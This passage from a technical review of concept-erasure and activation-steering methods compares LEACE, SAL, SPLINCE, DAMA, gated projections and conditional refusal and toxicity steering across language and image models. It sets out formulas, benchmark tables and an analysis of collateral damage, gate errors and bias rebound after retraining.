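Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on three LLaMA models and four models from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open language models. They used text from the kind of data each family was trained on and labelled it with an automatic part-of-speech tagger. They fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. In the table, the "Random" column shows the control with random subspaces of the same rank, and the last column shows the loss of a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency alone. All values are in bits per byte, and lower is better.

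| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

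Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They attribute the higher loss under SAL to additional collateral damage, and point out that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance.

LEACE also causes collateral damage. A predictor that lacked only part-of-speech information could still predict from token frequencies, so its loss need not exceed the frequency baseline, which is 2.66 bits in the Pythia tests. With LEACE, Pythia 6.9B has a loss of 3.57 bits. At least 0.91 bits must come from something other than the missing information, most likely from frozen layers that malfunction on unfamiliar inputs. Pythia 160M and 12B also do worse than the baseline.

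This argument does not apply to the LLaMA models, which stay below the baseline with LEACE. Their loss alone is not enough to tell how much of the increase comes from damage and how much from the model's need for the erased information. The increase of 1.04 bits in LLaMA 7B is not an upper limit on that need, because the model may still use nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves behind. The increase grows to 1.18 bits in the 13B model and 1.34 bits in the 30B model, which have more layers. Damage that builds up with depth would produce this pattern, but so would a greater reliance on grammar in larger models, and the Pythia results show no steady trend with size.

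A test on a control concept can separate the two explanations better than the overall loss can. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports such a test on English-to-Japanese translation models. After syntax was scrubbed from the encoder, a new linear classifier was trained to translate single content words from the encoder's last layer, which requires no syntax. Its performance fell only slightly. Scrubbing can therefore leave word meaning readable, but the test does not show whether the model's frozen decoder can still use it.

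### SPLINCE before the last layer

SPLINCE keeps the covariance with a control concept unchanged, but doing this in the middle layers can do more harm than good, and Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that the method sometimes fails there. They applied it to the last three, five and nine layers of Llama 2 7B, fitting each edit on already edited inputs, as in concept scrubbing.

The table extends the earlier test of how Llama models choose between "he" and "she". Each cell gives two odds ratios, the factors that multiply the odds of "he" when the stereotype score or the factual score rises by one unit. The unedited model has ratios of 3.59 and 15.71. An ideal edit would reduce the first to 1, meaning the stereotype score has no influence, and leave the second at 15.71.

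| Layers edited | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Last 3 | 1.14 / 4.07 | 1.04 / 14.30 | 1.00 / 37.94 |
| Last 5 | 0.86 / 5.29 | 0.63 / 14.35 | 0.64 / 15.09 |
| Last 9 | 1.18 / 6.48 | 0.90 / 26.12 | 0.87 / 78.17 |

LEACE on the last three layers comes closest to the ideal. SPLINCE on the last nine layers raises the factual ratio to five times its original value instead of preserving it. The ratio also changes erratically, falling back to 15.09 with five layers. On WinoBias, which tests linking pronouns to professions, SPLINCE's accuracy fell as the number of edited layers grew. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters suspect that the cause is the size of the constraint, since SPLINCE must preserve the covariance with 40 professions at once.

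The formula for the size of SPLINCE's edit supports this suspicion, because the edit grows with c², and protecting forty labels can make c² much larger than protecting one can.

The choice of layer also matters. After the last layer, only a linear map turns the vectors into token scores, so preserving a covariance preserves average differences in those scores. After a middle layer, the vectors enter attention, where the weights depend exponentially on products of two vectors. If an edit stretches a direction threefold in both vectors, that direction's contribution to the product grows ninefold. A difference of 0.5 between two token positions becomes 4.5, and the ratio of their attention weights rises from 1.6 to 90, so the model attends almost entirely to one position instead of dividing its attention between them.

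Middle layers also depend on information that does not covary with the final answer. To link a pronoun to a profession, the model must track word order and grammatical roles, which may be unrelated to which of the 40 professions is correct. SPLINCE does not protect this information, and it moves the vectors at least as far as LEACE does.

Tests on BERT suggest that earlier layers also contain less to preserve. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters edited one layer at a time without retraining the later ones. When gender and profession were strongly correlated, SPLINCE did better than LEACE and SAL in the later layers. At the strongest correlation, the length of the covariance vector for profession was 0.28 to 0.36 in layers 7 to 10, compared with 1.85 in layer 12. When the covariance is weaker, its estimated direction depends more on sampling noise, which SPLINCE preserves exactly.

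### Fitting on one position and editing others

In the Llama experiments, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters fitted each edit on the last token of every prompt but applied it to all tokens. Linear guardedness then holds only at the last position. At other positions, the concept may lie along a different direction, and the coordinates may have different correlations and means.

The running example with two coordinates shows what can go wrong. LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 0.36, because x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that at another position the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The same edit then causes a mean squared change of

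E(x₁ − 0.8x₂)² = 1 + 0.64 = 1.64,

more than four times as much. If the concept covaries only with x₂ at that position, the edit removes none of it and copies 80% of its covariance into the first coordinate. The cross-covariance becomes 28% longer than before.

Fitting a single edit on all positions together is only a partial solution, because the pooled cross-covariance is an average in which opposite directions at different positions can cancel. To guard every position, the edit must remove the concept's direction at each one, which raises the erasure rank.

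Fitting an edit on too few examples can also erase unrelated information. The WinoBias edits were fitted on the last-token vectors of 792 sentences, which can vary in at most 791 independent directions, out of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. The published SPLINCE formula uses a pseudoinverse that maps variation in all other directions to zero. Followed literally, it would remove many differences between tokens at other positions. Subtracting only the component to be erased, as the LEACE formula does, leaves those directions intact.

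A different mismatch arises in CALM, a method for suppressing harmful answers proposed in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025). CALM whitens the last-layer vectors, removes K directions typical of harmful answers, and reverses the whitening. It fits the whitening on vectors averaged over whole answers, but during generation it edits the vector for each next token. Averaging cancels most of the variation between words and keeps what the whole answer shares, such as its topic. Whitening then magnifies the directions that vary little between these averages, even if they vary a lot between single tokens.

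Belo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. A good edit raises perplexity for unsafe answers and leaves it unchanged for safe ones. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, removing 20 directions raised it from 5.85 to 8.81 for unsafe answers, but also from 3.90 to 5.59 for safe ones. The share of cases in which the unsafe answer had the lower perplexity rose from 22.4% to 25.4%. Removing only one direction lowered that share to 20.7% without raising perplexity for safe answers.

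The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B was much more easily damaged. Removing two directions raised the perplexity of safe answers from 3.66 to 7.11, and removing five raised it above 150. ProFS, an older method without whitening, removed 20 directions from the same model and raised perplexity only to 4.78. Belo and colleagues suspect that they had too few examples for the whitening. The mismatch between averaged answers and single tokens could also be responsible, but they did not test this.

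### Comparing layers in fine-tuned edits

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, compared edits to the first layer, the last layer and all layers in five models. They fine-tuned each model to make the vectors of occupation words perpendicular to those of gendered words, rather than using a fixed projection. A penalty kept the vectors in sentences with gendered words close to their original values.

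The table shows the results when training targeted only the occupation word's token. The first number in each cell is the score on SEAT-6, a test of gender association in which zero means no association. The second is the average accuracy or correlation on five language tasks, as a percentage.

| Model | No edit | First layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04 / 75.8 | 0.88 / 75.0 | 1.02 / 75.2 | 0.68 / 74.9 |
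| RoBERTa | 1.21 / 80.6 | 1.15 / 68.8 | 1.17 / 69.3 | 0.51 / 68.7 |
| ALBERT | 0.30 / 79.2 | 0.09 / 67.6 | 0.83 / 66.3 | 0.16 / 67.5 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26 / 70.9 | 1.19 / 71.0 | 1.11 / 70.7 | 0.70 / 71.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16 / 72.0 | 0.31 / 73.4 | 0.55 / 71.2 | 0.33 / 73.6 |

Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that editing all layers works best. It gave the lowest association in the three models that started with a strong one, and it reduced accuracy hardly any more than editing a single layer did. RoBERTa and ALBERT lost about 12 points whichever layers the training targeted, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused that damage. The choice of tokens mattered more in BERT. Targeting every token in the sentence at all layers lowered the task average to 69.9, five points below the result of targeting only the occupation word. Part of that gap comes from a task with only 146 test examples, but about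 three points remain when that task is excluded.

The case for editing every layer is weaker in a comparison with a fixed projection at BERT's first layer. On sentence pairs where no inference about gender is valid, BERT gave the correct "neutral" label an average probability of 82.3% before editing, 85.5% after the projection, and 87.8% after fine-tuning all layers. Fine-tuning with randomly chosen words reached 85.8%, so more than half of the gain from fine-tuning did not depend on choosing the right words. Accuracy on ordinary inference stayed near 81% throughout.

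Fine-tuning results are weak evidence for projecting at every layer of a frozen model, because fine-tuning can adjust all layers to one another, unlike a series of separately fitted projections.

### Selecting feed-forward layers

In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) chose layers by measuring where gender information affects a language model's output. They gave LLaMA prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and added noise to the profession's tokens. They then restored the original output of one feed-forward layer at one token position and measured how far the preference for "he" or "she" returned. They used a regression to separate the influence of the stereotype from that of factual gender.

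In LLaMA 7B, the effect appeared at the profession word in layers 0 to 5 and at the last token in layers 18 to 25. Attention must carry the information from the profession word to the last token, since feed-forward layers do not move information between positions. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the upper-middle layers because these seemed to carry less factual gender information. Their method, DAMA, multiplies a projection into the output weights of the selected feed-forward layers. It therefore acts at every token position, but it does not directly edit the attention outputs or the residual stream, so it does not guarantee linear guardedness.

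In a sweep that started at a fixed layer and added later ones, removing more dimensions or editing more layers reduced bias but raised perplexity. Including the last two layers worsened both bias and perplexity, probably because those layers counteract bias when the model is unedited. Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend editing the layers between about 65% and 93% of the way through the network.

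Removing 256 dimensions from each of nine layers in LLaMA 7B reduced the stereotype coefficient from 0.235 to about zero, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 26.1 to 28.9. But the coefficient for factual gender also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038. The model had lost 88% of its sensitivity to whether a word such as "king" means a man, and general measures of language ability barely reflected this loss.

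In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to protect factual gender in the same group of layers. They first replaced DAMA's projection with LEACE, which sets the rank automatically. They then added a rule, 2DAMA, that compares how strongly each direction is associated with stereotype and with factual gender, and spares some of the directions LEACE would remove. Sparing them gives up the guarantee of erasure. The table shows how much of each original coefficient remained after the edit.

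| Model | Edit | Stereotype remaining | Factual gender remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA | 62% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA with LEACE | 50% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA | 41% | 50% |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA with LEACE | 40% | 49% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 26% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | 32% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 53% | 63% |

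2DAMA preserves more factual gender than LEACE in all three models, but it also leaves more of the stereotype. In Llama 2 7B, the two coefficients shrink nearly together under every method, so 2DAMA may just be a weaker edit there. It looks more selective in Llama 2 13B, where it keeps 15 points more factual gender but only 9 points more stereotype. The tradeoff is worse in Llama 3 8B, where it keeps 16 points more factual gender and 21 points more stereotype. A fairer test would adjust the number of layers or the strength of each method until the same amount of stereotype remained, then compare how much factual gender was left.

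## Erasing only when the concept is present or relevant

An edit at one well-chosen layer still changes every input that passes through that layer, including inputs unrelated to the target concept. Gated erasure uses a rule or classifier, called a gate, to determine whether to apply the edit to each input. Inputs that are not edited keep their original vectors, so there is no collateral damage to them.

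### Reactive Class Artifact Compensation

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, developed gated erasure for image classifiers that rely on artifacts. These are details that accompany a class in the training data by accident, such as a plaster next to a harmless skin lesion. Their starting point is a constant projection called P-ClArC, which replaces each hidden vector a with

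h(a) = a − vvᵀ(a − z⁻).

Here v is the artifact's unit direction and z⁻ is the mean vector of images without the artifact. The formula moves every image to the average position of artifact-free images along v. To suppress several artifacts at once, with their directions as the columns of V, the formula becomes

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z⁻),

where z⁻ is now the mean over images that contain none of them.

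This can harm clean images because their positions along v vary. In a skin-lesion classifier, clean images with white patches of skin lay far along the direction for light reflections. In a bird classifier, the direction for an artifact that appeared only with one species had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the mean direction of another species.

The gated version, R-ClArC (Reactive Class Artifact Compensation), works as follows:

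1. Run the image through the network.
2. Compute the gate r(x), which returns the set of artifacts to suppress for image x.
3. If the set is empty, keep the first prediction. Otherwise, project the hidden vector and run the remaining layers again.

In a formula, with h(a, C) as the projection for a set of artifacts C:

h_r(a) = h(a, r(x)) if r(x) is not empty, and a otherwise.

Bareeva and colleagues tested three gates:

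- The class gate selects artifact c when the predicted class belongs to R_c, a list of classes associated with that artifact: r(x) = {c : predicted class of x ∈ R_c}.
- The concept gate selects c when a detector t_c finds it: r(x) = {c : t_c(x) = 1}. The detectors were linear classifiers on the same hidden vectors.
- The combined gate requires both conditions.

A class gate suppresses an artifact only when the model predicts a class for which the artifact is likely to matter, without checking whether the artifact is present. For example, a classifier may recognise horses by the striped hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Suppressing stripes only when the prediction is "horse" lets the classifier still use them to recognise zebras.

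### The image experiments

The 2024 experiments used three image networks that were already several years old. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first two groups contain only clean images, while the researchers added a light reflection to every skin image in the third group.

| Test images | Network | No edit | Constant projection | Class gate | Concept gate | Combined gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
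| Birds, ten artifacts suppressed | ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Birds, ten artifacts suppressed | VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Birds, ten artifacts suppressed | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Skin lesions | VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
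| Skin lesions, all contaminated | ResNet18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| Skin lesions, all contaminated | VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Skin lesions, all contaminated | EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

Gating prevented most of the damage to clean images. But a gate that never selected anything would also prevent it, so the contaminated images are the better test of erasure. VGG16 did much better on the contaminated images with constant projection than with any gate.

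Missed detections are the likely cause. Bareeva and colleagues measured how much of the evidence for VGG16's predictions came from the area of the reflection. Constant projection lowered this share from 46.3% to 21.1%, but the concept gate lowered it only to 38.6%. The gate's reduction was about 30% of constant projection's, which suggests that the gate selected only about a third of the images, although all of them contained the artifact. The detector had scored 93.4% on held-out data, but those data could contain up to five clean images per artifact image. At that ratio, a detector can reach that score while missing 40% of the artifacts.

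A class gate can also select too many images. In another experiment, the researchers trained a two-species bird classifier to predict species 1 whenever a green box appeared. The class gate selected every image with that prediction, including clean photographs of species 1, and the projection pushed many of them across the decision boundary. In ResNet18, clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.1%, the same drop as with constant projection. The concept gate kept clean accuracy at 97.6% and raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%. In VGG16, no version repaired the predictions for images with the box, so gating does not help when the projection fails on the images the gate selects.

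### What a perfect gate guarantees

Let μ₁ be the mean vector of inputs with the concept, μ₀ the mean of the others, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose the gate selects exactly the inputs with the concept, v points along δ, and z⁻ equals μ₀. The selected inputs then have the mean

μ₁ − vvᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) = μ₁ − δ = μ₀.

Both classes now have the same mean, so the concept is linearly guarded. If v instead has cosine similarity ρ with δ, the squared distance between the class means is still (1 − ρ²)‖δ‖².

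The reference point z⁻ matters more here than in a constant projection, where it shifts every vector equally and has no effect on guardedness. Bareeva and colleagues suggest gating LEACE in the same way, but LEACE moves both class means to the overall mean. If a fraction p of inputs has the concept, applying LEACE only to those inputs puts their mean at μ₀ + pδ, which leaves a fraction p of the original difference between the class means. Replacing E[X] with μ₀ in the LEACE formula corrects this.

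Gated projection also leaves an obvious nonlinear trace. All selected inputs end up at exactly the same position along v, while the others stay spread out. A classifier that checks for that position can identify every input that had the concept.

Moving the selected inputs without flattening them avoids this trace. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, proved that the smallest affine edit that changes only one class and makes the means equal is a translation:

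r(x) = x − δ for inputs with the concept, and r(x) = x for the others.

Suppose 10% of inputs have the concept, the class means are two standard deviations apart, and the coordinates within each class are uncorrelated with variance 1. The mean squared change is 1.36 for LEACE, 0.50 for gated projection and 0.40 for gated translation. Oracle LEACE, which also depends on the label, lowers it to 0.36 but changes every input.

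If the classes differ in spread, a nonlinear classifier can still tell them apart after a translation. *Representation Surgery* therefore derives a second edit that also matches the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀ of the two classes:

r(x) = μ₀ + A(x − μ₁), with A = Σ₁^(−1/2)(Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₀Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₁^(−1/2).

In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If both classes are normally distributed and the gate is perfect, their distributions become identical and no classifier can recover the concept. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) notes that the optimal transport map between two normal distributions is a translation only when their covariances are equal.

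Singh and colleagues tested both edits on Bias in Bios by moving the vectors of men's biographies towards those of women's. They trained a new profession classifier after each edit. With BERT, the gap in true-positive rate fell from 0.155 to 0.141 with translation and to 0.137 with LEACE. Matching the covariance as well lowered it to 0.093 but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. The pattern was the same with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. Translation offered no clear advantage over LEACE, but about half of the biographies were men's, so the gate could leave only about half of the inputs unedited.

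### Missed detections and false alarms

Real gates make errors. Let m be the share of inputs with the concept that the gate misses, and f the share of other inputs that it selects by mistake. After gated translation, the two class means are μ₀ + mδ and μ₀ − fδ, so the remaining difference is

(m + f)·δ.

Both kinds of error therefore restore linear leakage. Singh and colleagues used a small neural network as the gate, and it was 96.8% accurate. With classes of about equal size, roughly 6% of the mean difference should remain. With gated projection, however, if the errors are random, false alarms leave the mean of the other class unchanged, and the remaining difference is mδ.

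Average leakage can understate the harm from missed detections. Suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means two standard deviations apart, and the gate randomly misses 5% of inputs with the concept and fires on 5% of those without it. After translation, the best threshold along δ classifies 52% of inputs correctly, down from 84%. But every missed input keeps its original vector, so a frozen model can use the concept there exactly as before.

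False alarms, where the detector flags an input that lacks the concept, bring back collateral damage. When the concept is rare, most edited inputs may be false alarms. If 1% of inputs contain the concept and the detector's false positive and false negative rates are both 5%, then 84% of the edited inputs don't contain it. This is still far better than editing every input. But false alarms are unlikely to be random, since a detector tends to flag inputs that resemble the concept, such as pale skin when the concept is a reflection, so the damage falls on the related concepts that most need protection.

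Errors also add up across several gates. Ten detectors with independent false-alarm rates of 5% would select at least one artifact in 40% of clean images. This may explain why VGG16 lost 4.2 points on clean birds with concept gates but none with the combined gate.

Even a perfect gate does not protect a control concept within the inputs it selects. In the earlier chest radiograph example, 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without a tube. If a score separates sick from healthy patients by two standard deviations in both groups, gated translation shifts the score of every patient with a tube 1.54 standard deviations towards the healthy side. A frozen classifier with its threshold midway between the sick and healthy averages would then detect only about 29% of the sick patients with tubes, down from 84%.

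### Soft gates

A hard gate treats two nearly identical inputs differently if they fall on opposite sides of its threshold. A soft gate instead scales the edit by the probability that the concept is active. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, applied this idea to each coordinate separately. For a coordinate with value x, let f_i(x) be its probability density on inputs with concept i. If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that x came from concept i is

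π_i(x) = f_i(x) / Σ_m f_m(x).

The method, APP (Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities), replaces x with (1 − π_i(x))·x. It does so only within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean, because density estimates are unreliable further out.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared APP with full masking, which sets the coordinates most active for a concept to zero. They applied each method to the hidden vectors of Gemma 2 2B and to the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a much longer one with few active entries. On a news-topic dataset, APP on the hidden vectors lowered accuracy by 35 points more for the target topic than for the other topics on average, and raised perplexity by 0.39. Full masking produced a gap of 10 points and raised perplexity by 16.9. With an autoencoder of about 65,000 features, both methods produced a gap of 60 points, but perplexity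 rose by 0.23 with APP and 4.76 with full masking.

APP had the smallest rise in perplexity in all 25 comparisons on Gemma 2, but it did not always erase most selectively. AURA, an older method that dampens each coordinate by a fixed factor, had the largest difference in accuracy in 14 of the 25. Across models and datasets, partial suppression was more selective where the concepts' distributions overlapped less in the underlying representation, with a correlation of 0.77.

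APP does not guarantee linear guardedness. For example, if a coordinate is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, about a quarter of the difference in means remains after APP. The method also changes inputs without the concept whenever their values lie where the two distributions overlap, which lowers the mean of these inputs from 0 to −0.23.

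### Conditional steering in language models

Work on language models usually gates a steering vector rather than a projection. One reason, according to Singh and colleagues, is that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. Instead of erasing the distinction, they moved GPT-2's hidden vectors towards the non-toxic mean whenever the vectors were closer to the toxic mean. Translation reduced the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16%, and covariance matching reduced it to 9%. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with translation and to 30.7 with covariance matching, so the stronger edit also did more damage.

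Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which uses separate directions for the gate and the edit:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v.

Here v is a direction that makes the model refuse, α is the strength, and proj_c h is the projection of the hidden vector h onto a condition vector c, which represents harmful prompts. The function f is 1 if the cosine similarity between h and this projection exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A search over training prompts chooses the threshold, the layer and the direction of the comparison (above or below the threshold). Once a prompt meets the condition, the edit applies to all later steps.

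Without a gate, the refusal vector raised refusals on all kinds of prompts. With a gate, Qwen 1.5 refused 90.7% of 450 harmful prompts, up from 45.8% without the vector, and 2.2% of 500 harmless ones, up from zero. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Refusal rates do not measure whether the remaining answers became worse.

Later methods differ mainly in their gates. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates a vector only if its component along the feature direction is positive. This gate requires no training, but it also lets through half of the inputs without the feature if their components are centred on zero. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several gates for refusal, including AlphaSteer, which learns an input-dependent edit constrained to leave harmless inputs nearly unchanged.

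Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, used a soft gate for each token. Their method, DSAS, blends the original vector t with the steered vector T(t):

(1 − g(t))·t + g(t)·T(t),

where g(t) is the probability of unwanted content according to a logistic regression. They fitted it on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. If the regression cannot separate the two, g(t) is about the same everywhere and the method reverts to ordinary steering.

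The table gives the share of toxic answers, perplexity on Wikipedia, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5% / 13.7 / 60.8% | 18.5% / 14.8 / 53.1% | 29.4% / 10.7 / 74.2% |
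| Steering without a gate | 13.7% / 14.3 / 60.0% | 4.5% / 15.5 / 51.8% | 14.2% / 11.1 / 73.1% |
| The same steering with DSAS | 8.6% / 14.2 / 59.8% | 3.5% / 14.8 / 51.8% | 9.8% / 11.0 / 73.0% |
| CAST | 11.5% / 14.3 / 59.1% | 14.1% / 14.8 / 53.1% | 11.1% / 11.1 / 74.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% / 14.2 / 60.0% | 6.9% / 15.3 / 52.9% | 16.3% / 11.1 / 72.7% |

DSAS reduced toxicity more than the same steering without a gate in all three models. But on Gemma 2, gating with CAST left three times as many toxic answers as ungated steering. The model's perplexity and MMLU accuracy hardly changed, which would be consistent with the gate missing many toxic cases.

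Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, added gates for individual coordinates to CAST and DSAS:

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(s ⊙ q(h)) ⊙ v,

where g(h) is the existing gate and ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. The fixed mask s keeps only coordinates that reliably separate the concept from its absence. The mask q(h) keeps only those whose current value is more likely with the concept than without it. The edit therefore leaves alone any coordinate that already has an acceptable value.

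The next table uses a similar limit on lost capability. The concept columns show how often a model's text referred to one of seven everyday concepts, such as football or babies, relative to the unedited model.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B: toxic text | Gemma 3 4B: concept | Qwen3 1.7B: toxic text | Qwen3 1.7B: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.5% | 100% | 6.4% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.7% | 65% | 3.6% | 67% |
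| CAST with GAPS | 2.1% | 49% | 2.1% | 61% |
| DSAS | 3.5% | 68% | 4.1% | 66% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.5% | 53% | 2.3% | 59% |

In the best result for toxicity, Gemma's perplexity rose from 16.06 to 16.54, and the average probability it gave to correct MMLU answers fell from 0.586 to 0.569. Most of the improvement came from the mask that depends on the current value. With DSAS, that mask alone lowered toxicity to 1.3%, compared with 2.1% for the fixed mask alone.

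Removing a concept was much harder than reducing toxicity. Even with both masks, references to the seven concepts were still about half as frequent as before in Gemma and 60% as frequent in Qwen. The masks also shift different coordinates by different fractions of the mean difference, so the class means may still differ and a linear classifier may still detect the concept.

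## Retraining after erasure

Gates prevent damage only on the inputs they leave unedited. For edited inputs, a developer can try to repair the damage by retraining part of the network. But the target concept is often useful for the task, so retraining can bring it back. A test of retraining therefore has to measure both how much performance recovers and how much of the concept returns.

The effect of retraining after erasure depends on which weights it changes. A linear classifier refitted on the edited vectors can use only the information that is linearly available in them. Later layers retrained with the edit in place can also use nonlinear traces of the erased concept. Retraining the layers before the edit changes the vectors, so an edit fitted to the old class means may no longer equalise the new ones.

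### Refitting a linear classifier

LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE have the same kernel when SAL removes every direction of the cross-covariance, and they differ only in their range. As mentioned earlier, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters proved that this difference disappears when a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation. Let P_A and P_B be two projections with the same kernel. The proof has four steps:

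1. Define a map F that sends P_A x to P_B x. If P_A gives two vectors the same output, their difference lies in the shared kernel, so P_B also gives them the same output. F is therefore well defined, and it is linear.
2. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that F has an inverse.
3. A classifier with weights θ gives the score θᵀP_A x. On the other set of vectors, the weights F⁻ᵀθ (the transposed inverse of F applied to θ) give exactly the same score. Every set of scores available after one projection is thus available after the other.
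4. If the loss depends only on the scores and has a unique minimum, training reaches the same scores in both cases.

In the running example with two coordinates, the orthogonal projection outputs (0, x₂), LEACE outputs (0.8x₂, x₂), and SPLINCE with the protected direction (3, 1) outputs (3x₂, x₂). A linear classifier can produce any multiple of x₂, but nothing else, from each of these outputs.

The three erasure methods give different results if the classifier stays frozen or if training penalises large weights. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces the score x₂ is 1 after the orthogonal projection, 0.61 after LEACE and 0.10 after SPLINCE, so a penalty shrinks this score least after SPLINCE.

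The effect can be large when the two concepts are strongly associated. In the Bias in Bios test with professors, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters made profession and gender agree in up to 90% of the training biographies. At 90%, LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession, and SAL left 0.1%. This shrank the difference between the mean vectors of professors and others to about 26% of its length with LEACE and 3% with SAL. SPLINCE kept all of it. When they lowered the penalty on the weights far enough, the three methods became indistinguishable, as the theorem predicts.

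A second test erased the language of online comments (English, German or French) and kept their toxicity as the control concept. SPLINCE again gave the highest accuracy and worst-group accuracy when language and toxicity were strongly associated and the refitted classifier had a penalty.

On the full 28-profession Bias in Bios dataset, the methods tied after refitting, even when the refit included a penalty. The table shows profession accuracy and the gap in true-positive rate between women and men, in percentage points.

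| Edit | Frozen: accuracy | Frozen: gap | Refitted: accuracy | Refitted: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

The frozen classifier lost three points after SAL, and refitting regained all of them. The information about profession was still in the vectors, but SAL had moved or shrunk it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters suggest that the methods tie because gender and profession are less strongly related here than in the test with professors.

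Even without erasure, refitting the classifier raised its average accuracy per profession, which counts rare and common professions equally, from 65.5% to 72.9%. The right baseline for a refitted classifier is therefore one refitted on unedited vectors. In a comparison with the frozen original, the ordinary benefit of refitting would look like recovery from the erasure.

### How bias returns while gender stays guarded

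Bias rebounded more in the LEACE experiment by Belrose and colleagues described earlier. Refitting regained 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in bias. Refitting did not change the vectors, so gender remained as well guarded as before.

The gap can grow because guardedness fixes only the average score over all women and over all men. Suppose half of the women and a tenth of the men in a dataset are nurses. Let a classifier's score for "nurse" be higher by δ for nurses than for other people of the same gender, and let m_w and m_m be the average scores of women and men who are not nurses. Guardedness requires equal averages for the two genders:

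m_w + 0.5δ = m_m + 0.1δ, so m_m − m_w = 0.4δ.

Men must therefore score 0.4δ higher than women within each profession, so the gender gap grows as the classifier separates nurses from others more widely. If each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is midway between the lowest and highest group averages, the true-positive rates for men and women differ by 14 percentage points at δ = 1 and 19 at δ = 2.

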